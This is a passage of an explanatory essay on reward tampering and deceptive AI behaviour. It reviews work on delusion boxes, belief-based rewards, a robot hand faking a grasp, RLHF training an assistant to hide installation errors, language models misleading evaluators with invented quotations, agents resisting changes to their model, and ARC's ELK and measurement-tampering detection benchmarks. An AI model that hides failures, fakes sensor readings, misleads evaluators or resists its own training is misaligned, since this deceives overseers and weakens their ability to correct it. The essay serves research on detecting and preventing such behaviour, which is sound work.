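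A less extreme use of the history might still help. The reward function could trace the agent's position from its recorded moves and give no reward once they had led to the fake-diamond square. This would stop the trick and leave the agent free to find its own way to the diamond. But it works only because the designer knows that the square exists and what it does. The designer of the cleaning robot never thought of the cloth, so could not have forbidden the robot to drape it.

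The proof also depends on there being a policy that reliably does the task. In a random or unfamiliar environment, this generally requires observations that carry some information about the task, since a robot that can never tell where the diamonds are cannot reliably collect them. A record of the history also does not protect a reward function that the agent can replace, because a replaced function can no longer penalise the agent.

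### Rewards that depend on what the agent believes

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed a different answer to the delusion box. The agent infers a model of its environment from all its past actions and observations, then computes its utility from the model instead of from its observations. Hibbard took the idea from introspection. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. Caring about them gives him a reason to avoid any delusion that would leave him wrong about them. A film on television also changes what he observes, but he knows it is make-believe and does not update his picture of the real world.

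In one of his two worked examples, the environment contains a variable, s, that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, and then chance picks a new one. The agent observes s, but it can also overwrite its own observation with any value it likes. It scores 1 whenever the guess it made on the previous step matches s. An agent that keeps watching can predict s on three steps out of four and is right half the time on the other, so its average score is:

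¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875

If the agent permanently overwrites its observation, it loses track of s and its average score falls to 0.5, so it leaves the observation alone. If it instead scored 1 for matching its *observation*, it would overwrite the observation with its own guess, because it could then score 1 every time.

To behave this way, the agent must learn that s and its observation are different things. During a training period, it can overwrite the observation for a step or two and then stop. The old value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it. Cohen's agent runs a similar test with a piece of paper and ends up maximising what the camera sees. Hibbard's agent avoids this outcome because it already has a description of what to maximise, "the environment variable that is observed", and the test helps it find the matching part of its model.

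The weakest part of the approach is this description, which the designer has to write before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard concedes that the description may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. In his example, a utility function equals 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent must recognise both John Smith and health. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write such a description. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he added that the agent needs an accurate model, but pointed out that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler and more urgent failures than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

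Hibbard gave examples rather than a general proof, and his argument that the agent will keep observing the world depends on uncertainty. In his other example, the world follows a repeating sequence with a 1 percent chance of a break at every step, so old observations gradually become less reliable. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything and would gain nothing from observing again.

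Computing utility from the state of the world is also not enough by itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* divides the state into an inner part, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion part, such as the condition of the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on the inner part, the agent has no incentive to delude itself. But the sensor reading is also a function of the full state. If utility were defined as that reading, an agent with a perfect model would jam its sensors at the maximum. The designer therefore has to specify which parts of the agent's model represent the chessboard and which represent the sensors.

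Everitt and colleagues turn Hibbard's proposal into a reward function that receives the agent's belief state, Bₜ, instead of the raw observation. A belief state is the agent's internal summary of past observations and actions, which it uses to predict what it will observe next. It might be a list of probabilities or the internal activity of a neural network. Observations still matter because they keep the beliefs tied to the world.

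For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. If it misreads some belief states as "task done", the agent can score well by getting into those states without doing the task, which is the original problem in a new form. This might be manageable if the beliefs were a list of labelled probabilities, but the internal state of a neural network has no labels.

The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. A model that learns only to predict observations needs to track a diamond only if the diamond could affect a later observation. The real diamond on the board could, because the agent's view is clear at the start and the agent can clear it again by trying to add a fifth picture. A model that didn't track the real diamond would therefore sometimes make wrong predictions. If the pictures could never come off, a model could keep predicting four diamonds and always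 be right without representing any real diamond.

The reward function can encourage the agent to look for the truth by giving reward only when the agent's beliefs make clear that the task is complete. This helps only if some course of action would reveal the truth.

A belief state cannot hold more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward function can capture any task that a belief-based one can. Hibbard's utility functions are also history-based, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that they must depend on the whole history because the model does. Beliefs are more convenient, since the agent has already condensed a long history into what it needs for planning. Everitt and colleagues leave it to experiments to show which kind of reward function is easier to design or train.

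### What happens when the agent's model changes

Suppose a belief state consists of two numbers, the probability that the diamond is in the goal area and the probability that it is not. The reward function returns the first number, so an agent with the belief state (0.9, 0.1) receives 0.9. Further training then reverses the order in which the model stores the two probabilities. The board has not changed, and the agent is still 90 percent confident that the diamond is in the goal area, but its belief state is now (0.1, 0.9). The reward function still returns the first number, so the agent receives 0.1 and would get more reward by pushing the diamond out of the goal area.

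An agent that can foresee such a change might try to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to design the agent's planning:

- A "TI-considering" agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) takes into account that its later self, using a different model, will choose different actions. It may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model, which could mean resisting training that would improve it. It could also accept the new model and make sure that the reward function changes to match.
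- A "TI-ignoring" agent chooses each action as if its present model would also choose all its later actions. It has no instrumental goal to influence its future model, so it neither resists training nor tampers with the model.

The result for the TI-ignoring agent holds only if the reward function is fixed and the model is private, meaning that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If an engineer monitored the agent's beliefs and reacted to them, the model would no longer be private, and the agent could have a reason to influence it.

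A TI-ignoring agent would not interfere with the training that swapped the two numbers, but a fixed reward function would keep rewarding the first number after the swap. The designer would have to stop training the model, or check after each round that the reward function still interpreted the beliefs correctly.

### Can the intended range be defined without the task?

The definition of tampering depends on the designer's purpose, which determines both the *task-relevant* facts and the *intended* range. Someone testing image-recognition software on the same board might ask the agent to tape pictures of diamonds to the lens, and doing so would then be the task rather than tampering. Everitt and colleagues similarly argue that tampering with the reward function cannot be identified from an environment's states, actions and transitions until someone has decided which part of the environment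 counts as the reward function.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* tries to reduce how much the designer has to specify. Its agent makes two predictions about each state it might reach: how likely it is to observe each reward there, and how likely it is that the designer's true utility function assigns that reward. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. Suppose a chess agent can receive a reward of −1, 0 or 1 and doesn't know which positions are wins. It might give each value a one-in-three chance of being the true one. But if it rigs its sensor to always show 1, it is certain to observe 1. The two predictions then disagree, so the agent may not rig the sensor, even though the designer never explicitly prohibited it.

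To make the second kind of prediction, the agent needs some states in which the designer can guarantee that the reward signal is accurate. In a toy experiment with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. The ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with a rigged signal and received the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent had only states with accurate signals to choose from. Guaranteeing the signal in a few states is much easier than specifying the whole boundary of the intended range, but it still requires someone who knows what an accurate signal is. The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

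Another approach compares observations with one another, without reference to the task. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant and a human who share the same goals, which only the human knows at first. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if a person could produce the second from the first without knowing the state of the world, but not the reverse. For instance, a sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred copy because anyone can blur a photograph.

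This definition does not name an intended task, but it is hard to apply to the fake diamonds. If the state of the board includes the pictures on the lens, any action with the same effect on the state also leaves the same pictures there, so the taping does not count as interference. It could count only after someone had separated the pictures from the rest of the state, as Θₜ does in the earlier model.

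Interference is also not always bad. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with exactly the human's goals must sometimes take interfering actions, even when the human plays optimally, because its choice of what to hide can communicate something that only it knows. The assistant may also help by withholding information if the person makes more mistakes when given all of it. At the level of whole policies rather than single actions, an optimal pair of policies without interference always exists, but it may require the human to communicate through an unnatural convention. A loss of information is therefore not enough to identify tampering, because one also has to know what the person needed the information for.

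Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, instead writes down the relevant facts in advance. In a small simulated world, people get thirsty and a neural network can bring them water. The score for harm depends on what happens to the person, not on any report about it. It is 1 if the person gets clean water, 0.2 if help comes too late and 0 if anyone receives poisoned water. A sensor or another network can make the person's condition observable but does not determine what counts as harm.

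This settles which facts are relevant, but the network still has to learn them from a source that could be wrong. Balogh identified the conditions the method depends on by running trials with a falsified witness (the sensor or network that reveals the person's condition) and by calculating how much contamination from later sources the learned judgement can tolerate. When the network cannot predict an action's outcome, it treats it as the worst possible one. Balogh could specify everything in advance because the water world reduces to 27 combinations of need, water, time and action. The guarantees cover only the worlds declared at the start.

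## The robot hand that moved between the camera and the object

Everitt and colleagues designed their board so that an agent could fake a diamond. OpenAI had already encountered similar behaviour by accident while training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people scoring the robot watched it through that camera, and their scores rewarded it for appearing to grasp the object.

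### How people's choices became a reward

OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team wanted to train agents on tasks for which a reward function is hard to write. Their method learns one from people's choices:

1. The agent acts, at first randomly.
2. A person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal.
3. The system fits a reward function, in the form of a neural network, to all the choices so far.
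4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise this learned reward, and the system asks about new clips.

The method is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies now use to train chat models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published the same year, give the details. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. If R₁ and R₂ are the learned rewards added up over each clip, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is:

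exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A clip that scores 2 points higher than the other should be chosen about 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit people's choices.

The method modeled human error as a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. This didn't account for an optical illusion like the fake grasp, which misleads people in the same direction every time. The method also involved training several copies of the reward network and asking people about the clips on which the copies disagreed most. If evaluators consistently preferred the fake grasp, the copies would probably agree about it, and the system would seldom query people about it again.

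To fix the problem, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth and tell a hand around the object from a hand in front of it. The learning method stayed the same, but somebody had to notice that evaluators needed this help before the lines could be added.

OpenAI published only a couple of sentences and a short animation about the case. It did not report how many comparisons were used in training, how often the trick fooled evaluators, or how well the robot grasped objects once the lines were there. The main text of Christiano and colleagues' paper does not mention the hand. The case therefore shows that ordinary training on human choices can produce this behaviour, but it provides almost no evidence of how often that happens. Nor does it show that the robot modelled its evaluators, since training could have reinforced the trick after a few chance successes.

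Whether this counts as input tampering is debatable. The camera worked and the video was accurate, but the hand had moved to a place where the video looked much the same whether or not the hand held anything. The designers had relied on the video to show the difference.

### What the evaluator believes about the unseen part

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned the problem into a general theory. Let G(s) be the intended return, meaning the total intended reward of a whole sequence of states s. The evaluator never sees s, only an observation O(s), and forms a belief B about which sequences might lie behind it. The evaluator then judges what they saw by the average return under that belief:

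G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The sum runs over every sequence s′ the evaluator considers possible. Given unlimited comparisons, a learning system that wrongly assumes the evaluator saw everything will learn G_obs instead of G. It then trains the agent to do whatever leaves the evaluator with the most favorable beliefs about what happened.

The evaluator's caution may help very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. A hand that tries to grasp succeeds 60 percent of the time and otherwise visibly drops the object. When the evaluator sees what looks like a grasp, they assign probability b to it being real. Trying to grasp then scores 0.6b on average, while hovering in front of the object scores b every time. Hovering scores higher for any b above zero, because suspicion lowers the score of real grasps just as much. The white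 lines, unlike general suspicion, let the evaluator form different beliefs about a clip of a real grasp and a clip of hovering.

Lang and colleagues measure how wrong the evaluator is in each direction. The overestimation error of a sequence is G_obs − G when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive and 0 otherwise. They then define two failures, each relative to a policy that is truly optimal:

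- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent's average overestimation error is higher, and so is its average observed return.
- *Overjustification*: the agent's average underestimation error is lower, but so is its average intended return. It has paid too much to make its good work visible.

Neither definition refers to what the agent intends. The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it. The advisor ends up better informed, but the student is worse off because they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

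Assuming that each state always produces the same observation, Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy would have scored as well with the evaluator, then the learned policy shows at least one of these failures. For any policy, average observed return minus average intended return equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The learned policy has a higher observed return and a lower intended return than a truly optimal one, so this difference is larger for the learned policy, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

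### A failed installation, hidden or shown

Their main worked example is an assistant that installs software while the user reads a log. Installing a graphics driver earns a reward of 1. The assistant can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages by adding an instruction to the command. A successful installation then still appears in the log, but a failed one does not. The user dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts an extra 1.

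If the log mentions only the driver, the user cannot tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. The user's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure. The table shows the returns in two situations.

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: intended return | Same: observed return | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: intended return | Same: observed return |
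|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

In the first situation, the assistant that hides errors succeeds half the time, for a total of 11. Otherwise it fails, for a true total of −5, but the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped (worth 1) and so values the log at −2. The average of 11 and −2 is 4.5, which is higher than the 3.5 for honest logging. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation.

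More suspicion from the user would fix this case. If r is the extra penalty for a hidden failure, honest logging is the better choice once suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + r), which is 83 percent here. If the user minded concealment more, with r = 5, the threshold would be only 50 percent.

In the second situation, installing CUDA will probably fail, so the assistant should stop. But a suspicious user takes the short log as a sign of concealment and gives stopping the lowest score. The assistant therefore attempts the installation and logs the likely failure, mainly to show that it is hiding nothing. This overjustification lowers the return from 1 to −2.5. A more trusting user wouldn't lead the assistant to stop either. If the installation has any chance of success, attempting it and hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping and a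 success produces a better one. When the chance of success is between zero and one third, ordinary RLHF can't arrive at the best policy, however suspicious or trusting the user is.

Trust can also be too high. In a second example, the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a numerical package whose installer reports only errors. A user who sees no message and is 90 percent sure that NumPy is there credits the assistant with installing it, so the assistant learns to skip the installation. If the user is only 10 percent sure, the assistant turns on a long log that the user would rather not read.

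### When the choices reveal what the evaluator wants

Ordinary RLHF goes wrong here partly because it uses a wrong model of the evaluator. If evaluators see everything, their choices determine the return of every sequence up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. With partial observations, their choices determine only belief-weighted averages of returns, even if RLHF uses an exact model of what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. Lang and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity consists of every change to the returns that some reward on individual states could produce without altering those averages. They write it as ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** turns returns into belief-weighted averages and **Γ** turns rewards on states into returns. If only the zero change qualifies, the choices identify the return.

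The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Both outcomes are worth 11, but if the user thinks they are equally likely, a system can infer only that their average is 11 from the user's choices. Values of 1 for an honest success and 21 for one with errors suppressed fit every choice just as well. A system that settled on those values would hide errors, even if it understood the user's beliefs perfectly.

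The NumPy example passes. A log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the assistant skipped it. We can calculate that skipping it is worth 1 from other logs, which involve the same states in different combinations and which the user can't misread. If the user is 90 percent confident that NumPy is installed and values the ambiguous log at 5.5, then 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so a quiet installation must be worth 6.

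In simulations with an artificial evaluator, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that had access to the evaluator's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four settings, while the informed version found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, since the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain in that setting. In the fourth setting, the assistant kept hiding errors.

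Lang and colleagues also prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. Using this result still requires finding out what the evaluator believes, and no one forms probabilities over every possible history of a computer. The researchers suggest modelling people's expectations about the features they care about instead. They also mention combining a few labour-intensive evaluations of the full record with many easier partial ones, or letting evaluators question the system about what it did.

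### Crediting the behaviour the evaluator thought they saw

Lang and Forré (2025) return to the robot hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, where they develop the idea of features. If the evaluator praises a clip because they believe the hand grasped the ball, the system should credit the praise to grasping, not to what the hand really did. Suppose the only feature that matters is whether the hand holds the ball. The evaluator believes it does and gives a score of 1, so holding the ball must be worth 1. The feature's true value in that clip is 0, so hovering gets no reward, and the system learns the right preference from feedback based on a false belief.

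With more features, ambiguity can return. If evaluators always believe "holding the ball" and "hand near the ball" together, we can infer only the combined value of the two from their scores. A clip in which they see the hand near the ball but clearly not holding it would let us separate the values. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the linear span of the evaluator's beliefs, taken over all observations, includes every combination of features that can occur in the environment.

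This approach is demanding because the system must determine both what the evaluator believed about the clip and whether the hand really held the ball. An engineer who could reliably measure whether the hand held the ball might simply reward that. The approach is more useful when people care about features that a capable model can recognise but nobody can write down. Lang and Forré therefore propose building the belief model from the internal representations of large pretrained models. The belief model need not match the evaluator's features exactly, as long as it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true belief model allows. Their paper is theoretical, and they call the practical proposal preliminary.

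Even an evaluator who sees everything might misjudge an output. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong more generally when people are very uncertain about the present state of the world or about what will happen later. For example, an evaluator who reads every word of a piece of advice still has to guess how it will turn out.

### Persuasive answers from a language model

Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's action. This assumption excludes an assistant that reports on its own work, such as one that manages a person's savings and falsely says they are growing. A language model that answers questions is a simpler case, because its output is both its action and what the evaluator reads.

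Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what such training does to real evaluators. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, on 250 questions for each task. No evaluator saw the same question twice.

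Wen and colleagues trained two models to answer the questions, one with a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other with one fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
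|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so carelessness does not explain the errors. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

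The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with selective quotations or invented statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's attempt passed 58.3 percent, though evaluators could more easily see that it was wrong.

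The evaluators had the real passage and the real program, and they received these outputs unaltered. The outputs themselves misled them, so this is specification gaming without input tampering in the strict sense. An invented quotation comes closest to tampering, because a hurried reader relies on it instead of the passage. But untimed readers established the correct answers, so more time would have helped that reader, whereas no amount of time with the robot's video would have revealed what the hand was holding.

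The study may also be weaker evidence about ordinary training than it seems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and reran part of the question-answering experiment. They report on ICLR Blogposts, the blog of the conference that published the original study, that the code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but no passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.

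Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on more than the missing text. The original study's first author defended the design by saying that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help and that the original paper never mentioned the restriction.

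They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study, so the evaluators' error rates still measure how people judged these particular models. But a reward model without the passage has much less to go on than a reader with three minutes to study it. The persuasive arguments may therefore be due more to the missing passage than to the weaknesses of human readers. The programming results have a milder version of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

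## A diamond vault with faked sensors: detecting false measurements

OpenAI helped the evaluators of its robot hand by adding lines to their only camera view. A designer could also add more cameras, so that a trick that fools one is visible on another. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked what people could still find out if a system could fool every camera they installed.

In ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), an AI system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The system's predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning algorithm searches for a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with a camera. The plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can't tell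 from the footage alone whether the diamond is safe.

The predictor may contain the missing information, because an accurate forecast of the footage can depend on whether a plan tampers with the cameras. ARC calls the problem of training a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). One approach is to train a "reporter" that interprets the predictor and answers questions about the vault. *Core assumptions of ELK*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" reports whether the diamond is really in the vault, and a "human simulator" reports whether people will believe that it is. Their answers match whenever people judge the vault correctly. Those are also the only cases where people can supply reliable training answers, so the training data doesn't favor the direct translator. Cohen's agent faced the same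 ambiguity about what its reward represented.

### Sensors that fail together

Adding sensors helps a great deal if they fail independently. Suppose that when the diamond is gone, each sensor has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting that it is there. Three independent sensors will all be wrong with probability 0.05³, or about once in 8,000 cases.

Now suppose that 1 percent of the plans that lose the diamond include an action that falsifies every sensor, such as replacing the software that collects their readings. The sensors still err independently under the other 99 percent. With n sensors, the chance that all of them are wrong is:

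0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ

| Number of sensors | All wrong, independent errors only | All wrong, with the shared action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.012% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1.000% |

Going from three sensors to ten barely changes the last column, because the extra sensors catch only plans that fool some sensors but not others.

A 1 percent risk matters because the planner chooses plans for their perfect readings rather than at random. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 keep the diamond safe and produce perfect readings. If the sensors err only independently, about one of the other 9,900 plans also produces perfect readings. With the shared action, about 100 do, so a plan chosen for its perfect readings has roughly a 50 percent chance of losing the diamond.

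The sensors therefore have to remain independent under anything the system might do, as well as under ordinary faults. *Some hacky ELK ideas*, an Alignment Forum post, considers holding back some of the data and suggests that this works best when faking the held-back data takes work unrelated to faking the rest. A scale under the diamond might qualify, since replacing the camera software wouldn't affect it. But ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a simulated vault with two cameras and a pressure plate, where a robot can fake all three readings by pushing diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight onto the plate. ARC's general problem assumes that a system can fool any combination of sensors.

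### The normal reason for a reading

If the readings are identical, a detector has to use something else. ARC's 2022 proposal examines why the predictor expects the diamond to appear on camera:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal calculations, for why it forecasts a diamond in these situations.
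3. When a new plan produces the same forecast, check whether the explanation still applies.

Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The image normally stays the same because the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms. During the robbery that arrangement changes, and the image stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. So the usual explanation no longer holds, even though the footage looks normal.

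ARC calls this "mechanistic anomaly detection". It looks for unusual processing, which can occur even on an ordinary-looking input, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

### Four datasets of real and staged successes

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests the vault problem experimentally. Each example in its datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector never sees in training. In the *trusted set*, every measurement matches the true answer. The *untrusted set* is broader and includes "fake positives", in which every measurement indicates success although the outcome is a failure. The detector has to distinguish these from "real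 positives", in which the success is real.

The split mirrors how training could plausibly proceed. A system might first learn from human demonstrations, which people understand well enough to rule out tampering. Reinforcement learning might then lead it to behaviour that people no longer understand.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Trusted set | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the vault after some Python code runs? | The vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | Code built from 29 templates that never cause tampering | 25,000 |
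| Generated stories | Does an AI in a story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would conclude from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Simple stories from a narrower set of prompts | 3,825 |
| Text properties | Does a passage meet the last condition on a list? | Whether a revised passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Conditions and revisions without tampering | 5,313 |
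| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Whether it passes each test | Functions of at most four lines | 113,560 |

In one fake positive from the diamond data, the robber's code removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. Other code has already fixed the shine reading at the diamond's value and made the vault's description always include the word "Diamond". In the programming data, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first one. It passes both its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

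The text-properties data are more contrived. If a passage meets the last condition on the list, a language model adds joy, confident predictions and a disguised film reference. Earlier rules can add similar material, so all three measurements may be positive even when the passage fails the last condition.

### Turning a predictor of measurements into a detector

Roger and colleagues compared their detectors with two simple baselines. For the first, they trained a language model on only the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements would be positive, hoping it would learn to track the diamond. For the second, they trained a model on both sets to predict each measurement and whether all would be positive. This "pure prediction model" might be less confident about fake positives than real ones, since an attempt to tamper could fail.

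Most of the other techniques keep the pure prediction model fixed and add a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input:

- *Retraining on trusted data* fits a new probe to the trusted set. It works if the probe picks up the true outcome instead of the readings.
- *Probing for evidence of tampering* uses untrusted examples with conflicting measurements, such as a vault that has a diamond's shine but not its hardness. The conflict suggests that something interfered with a measurement. The probe learns to tell these examples from trusted ones, and the researchers then apply it to examples in which every measurement is positive.
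- *Dirtiness probing* learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, both real and fake. It works if fake positives look less like the trusted examples than real ones do.
- *Probing after concept erasure* (PACE) first finds the average difference in internal activity between untrusted examples with all measurements positive and those with at least one negative. It removes that difference from the activity and fits a probe to the trusted set. Real and fake positives have the same readings, so information about the readings can't separate them.
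- *Exclusion fine-tuning* keeps training the whole model. The model learns to predict individual measurements on all the data, but the part that predicts whether *all* will be positive skips the untrusted positives. That part should then come to depend on the true outcome without learning how tampering produces positive readings.

For an upper bound, Roger and colleagues also trained detectors on the true answers, which a real overseer would not have.

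### The 2023 scores

The score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the diamond data, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. PACE scored slightly higher on average than exclusion fine-tuning but seemed less reliable across the dataset's eight versions. All four beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close the techniques come to the upper bound. Its results section describes them all as well short of it, but its summary table lists four of them as close.

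| Dataset | Compared with the simple baselines | Compared with training on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | Probing for evidence of tampering did best; dirtiness probing and PACE also improved on the baselines; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly | All fell well short of a nearly perfect score |
| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing did better | Both fell short |
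| Function correctness | No technique did better | All fell well short |

On the story data, retraining a probe on trusted examples scored below 0.5, so it tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

A detector also needs a cut-off score. Roger and colleagues modelled the diamond scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for fake positives and one for real positives, and chose a cut-off meant to let through 5 percent of the fakes. Probing for evidence of tampering let through 3.8 percent, and dirtiness probing let through 3.5 percent.

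These results don't show that the probes found a representation of the diamond. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the scores hardly changed. This suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in the data and little on prior knowledge of Python. A version of exclusion fine-tuning that left out part of the procedure scored 0.90, slightly more than the full version, so the method seems to work for a reason other than the intended one.

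The scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small by 2026 standards, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). For each set of measurements, the researchers chose the smallest model that could predict it accurately.

### Where the datasets are easier or harder than real cases

In some ways the datasets make detection too easy. Researchers built the tampering into the examples, so no system had searched for a way past the detector. The diamond test also left out vaults where the diamond was safe but tampering would have turned at least one measurement positive even if the diamond had been missing. In the programming data, the model sees the tests in advance, which Roger and colleagues call very unrealistic.

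In other ways the datasets may be too hard. Real tampering often only partly succeeds. If a system hacks only one of two cameras, the footage will conflict, whereas an honest plan that fails will usually leave both cameras showing an empty vault. Probing for evidence of tampering depends on this difference. In the text and programming data, however, measurements often conflict for innocent reasons, such as an ordinary bug in a program. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether their techniques failed there because of real weaknesses or because the data lacked this difference.

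They also chose not to ask a capable model what had happened. That would have worked on at least some of the data, since the stories' "true" outcomes came from GPT-4's answers to such questions. But they expected that a model that knew more than people would tend to say what people would believe had happened, as a human simulator does.

One of their experiments produced a similar error in a probe. They added a note to each story stating whether the auditor's measurements would conflict and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe for evidence of tampering then failed, apparently because it learned to predict whether the auditor would notice tampering instead of whether any had occurred. Training a full model from scratch for the same task worked much better, with some versions scoring 0.90 to 0.95.

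### Can a model's knowledge serve as a reward input?

A reliable detector of false measurements could be built into the reward function, so that a system would get no reward for faking success. This would be a practical version of the belief-based rewards proposed for the gridworld and, like them, would depend on interpreting a model's internal state correctly.

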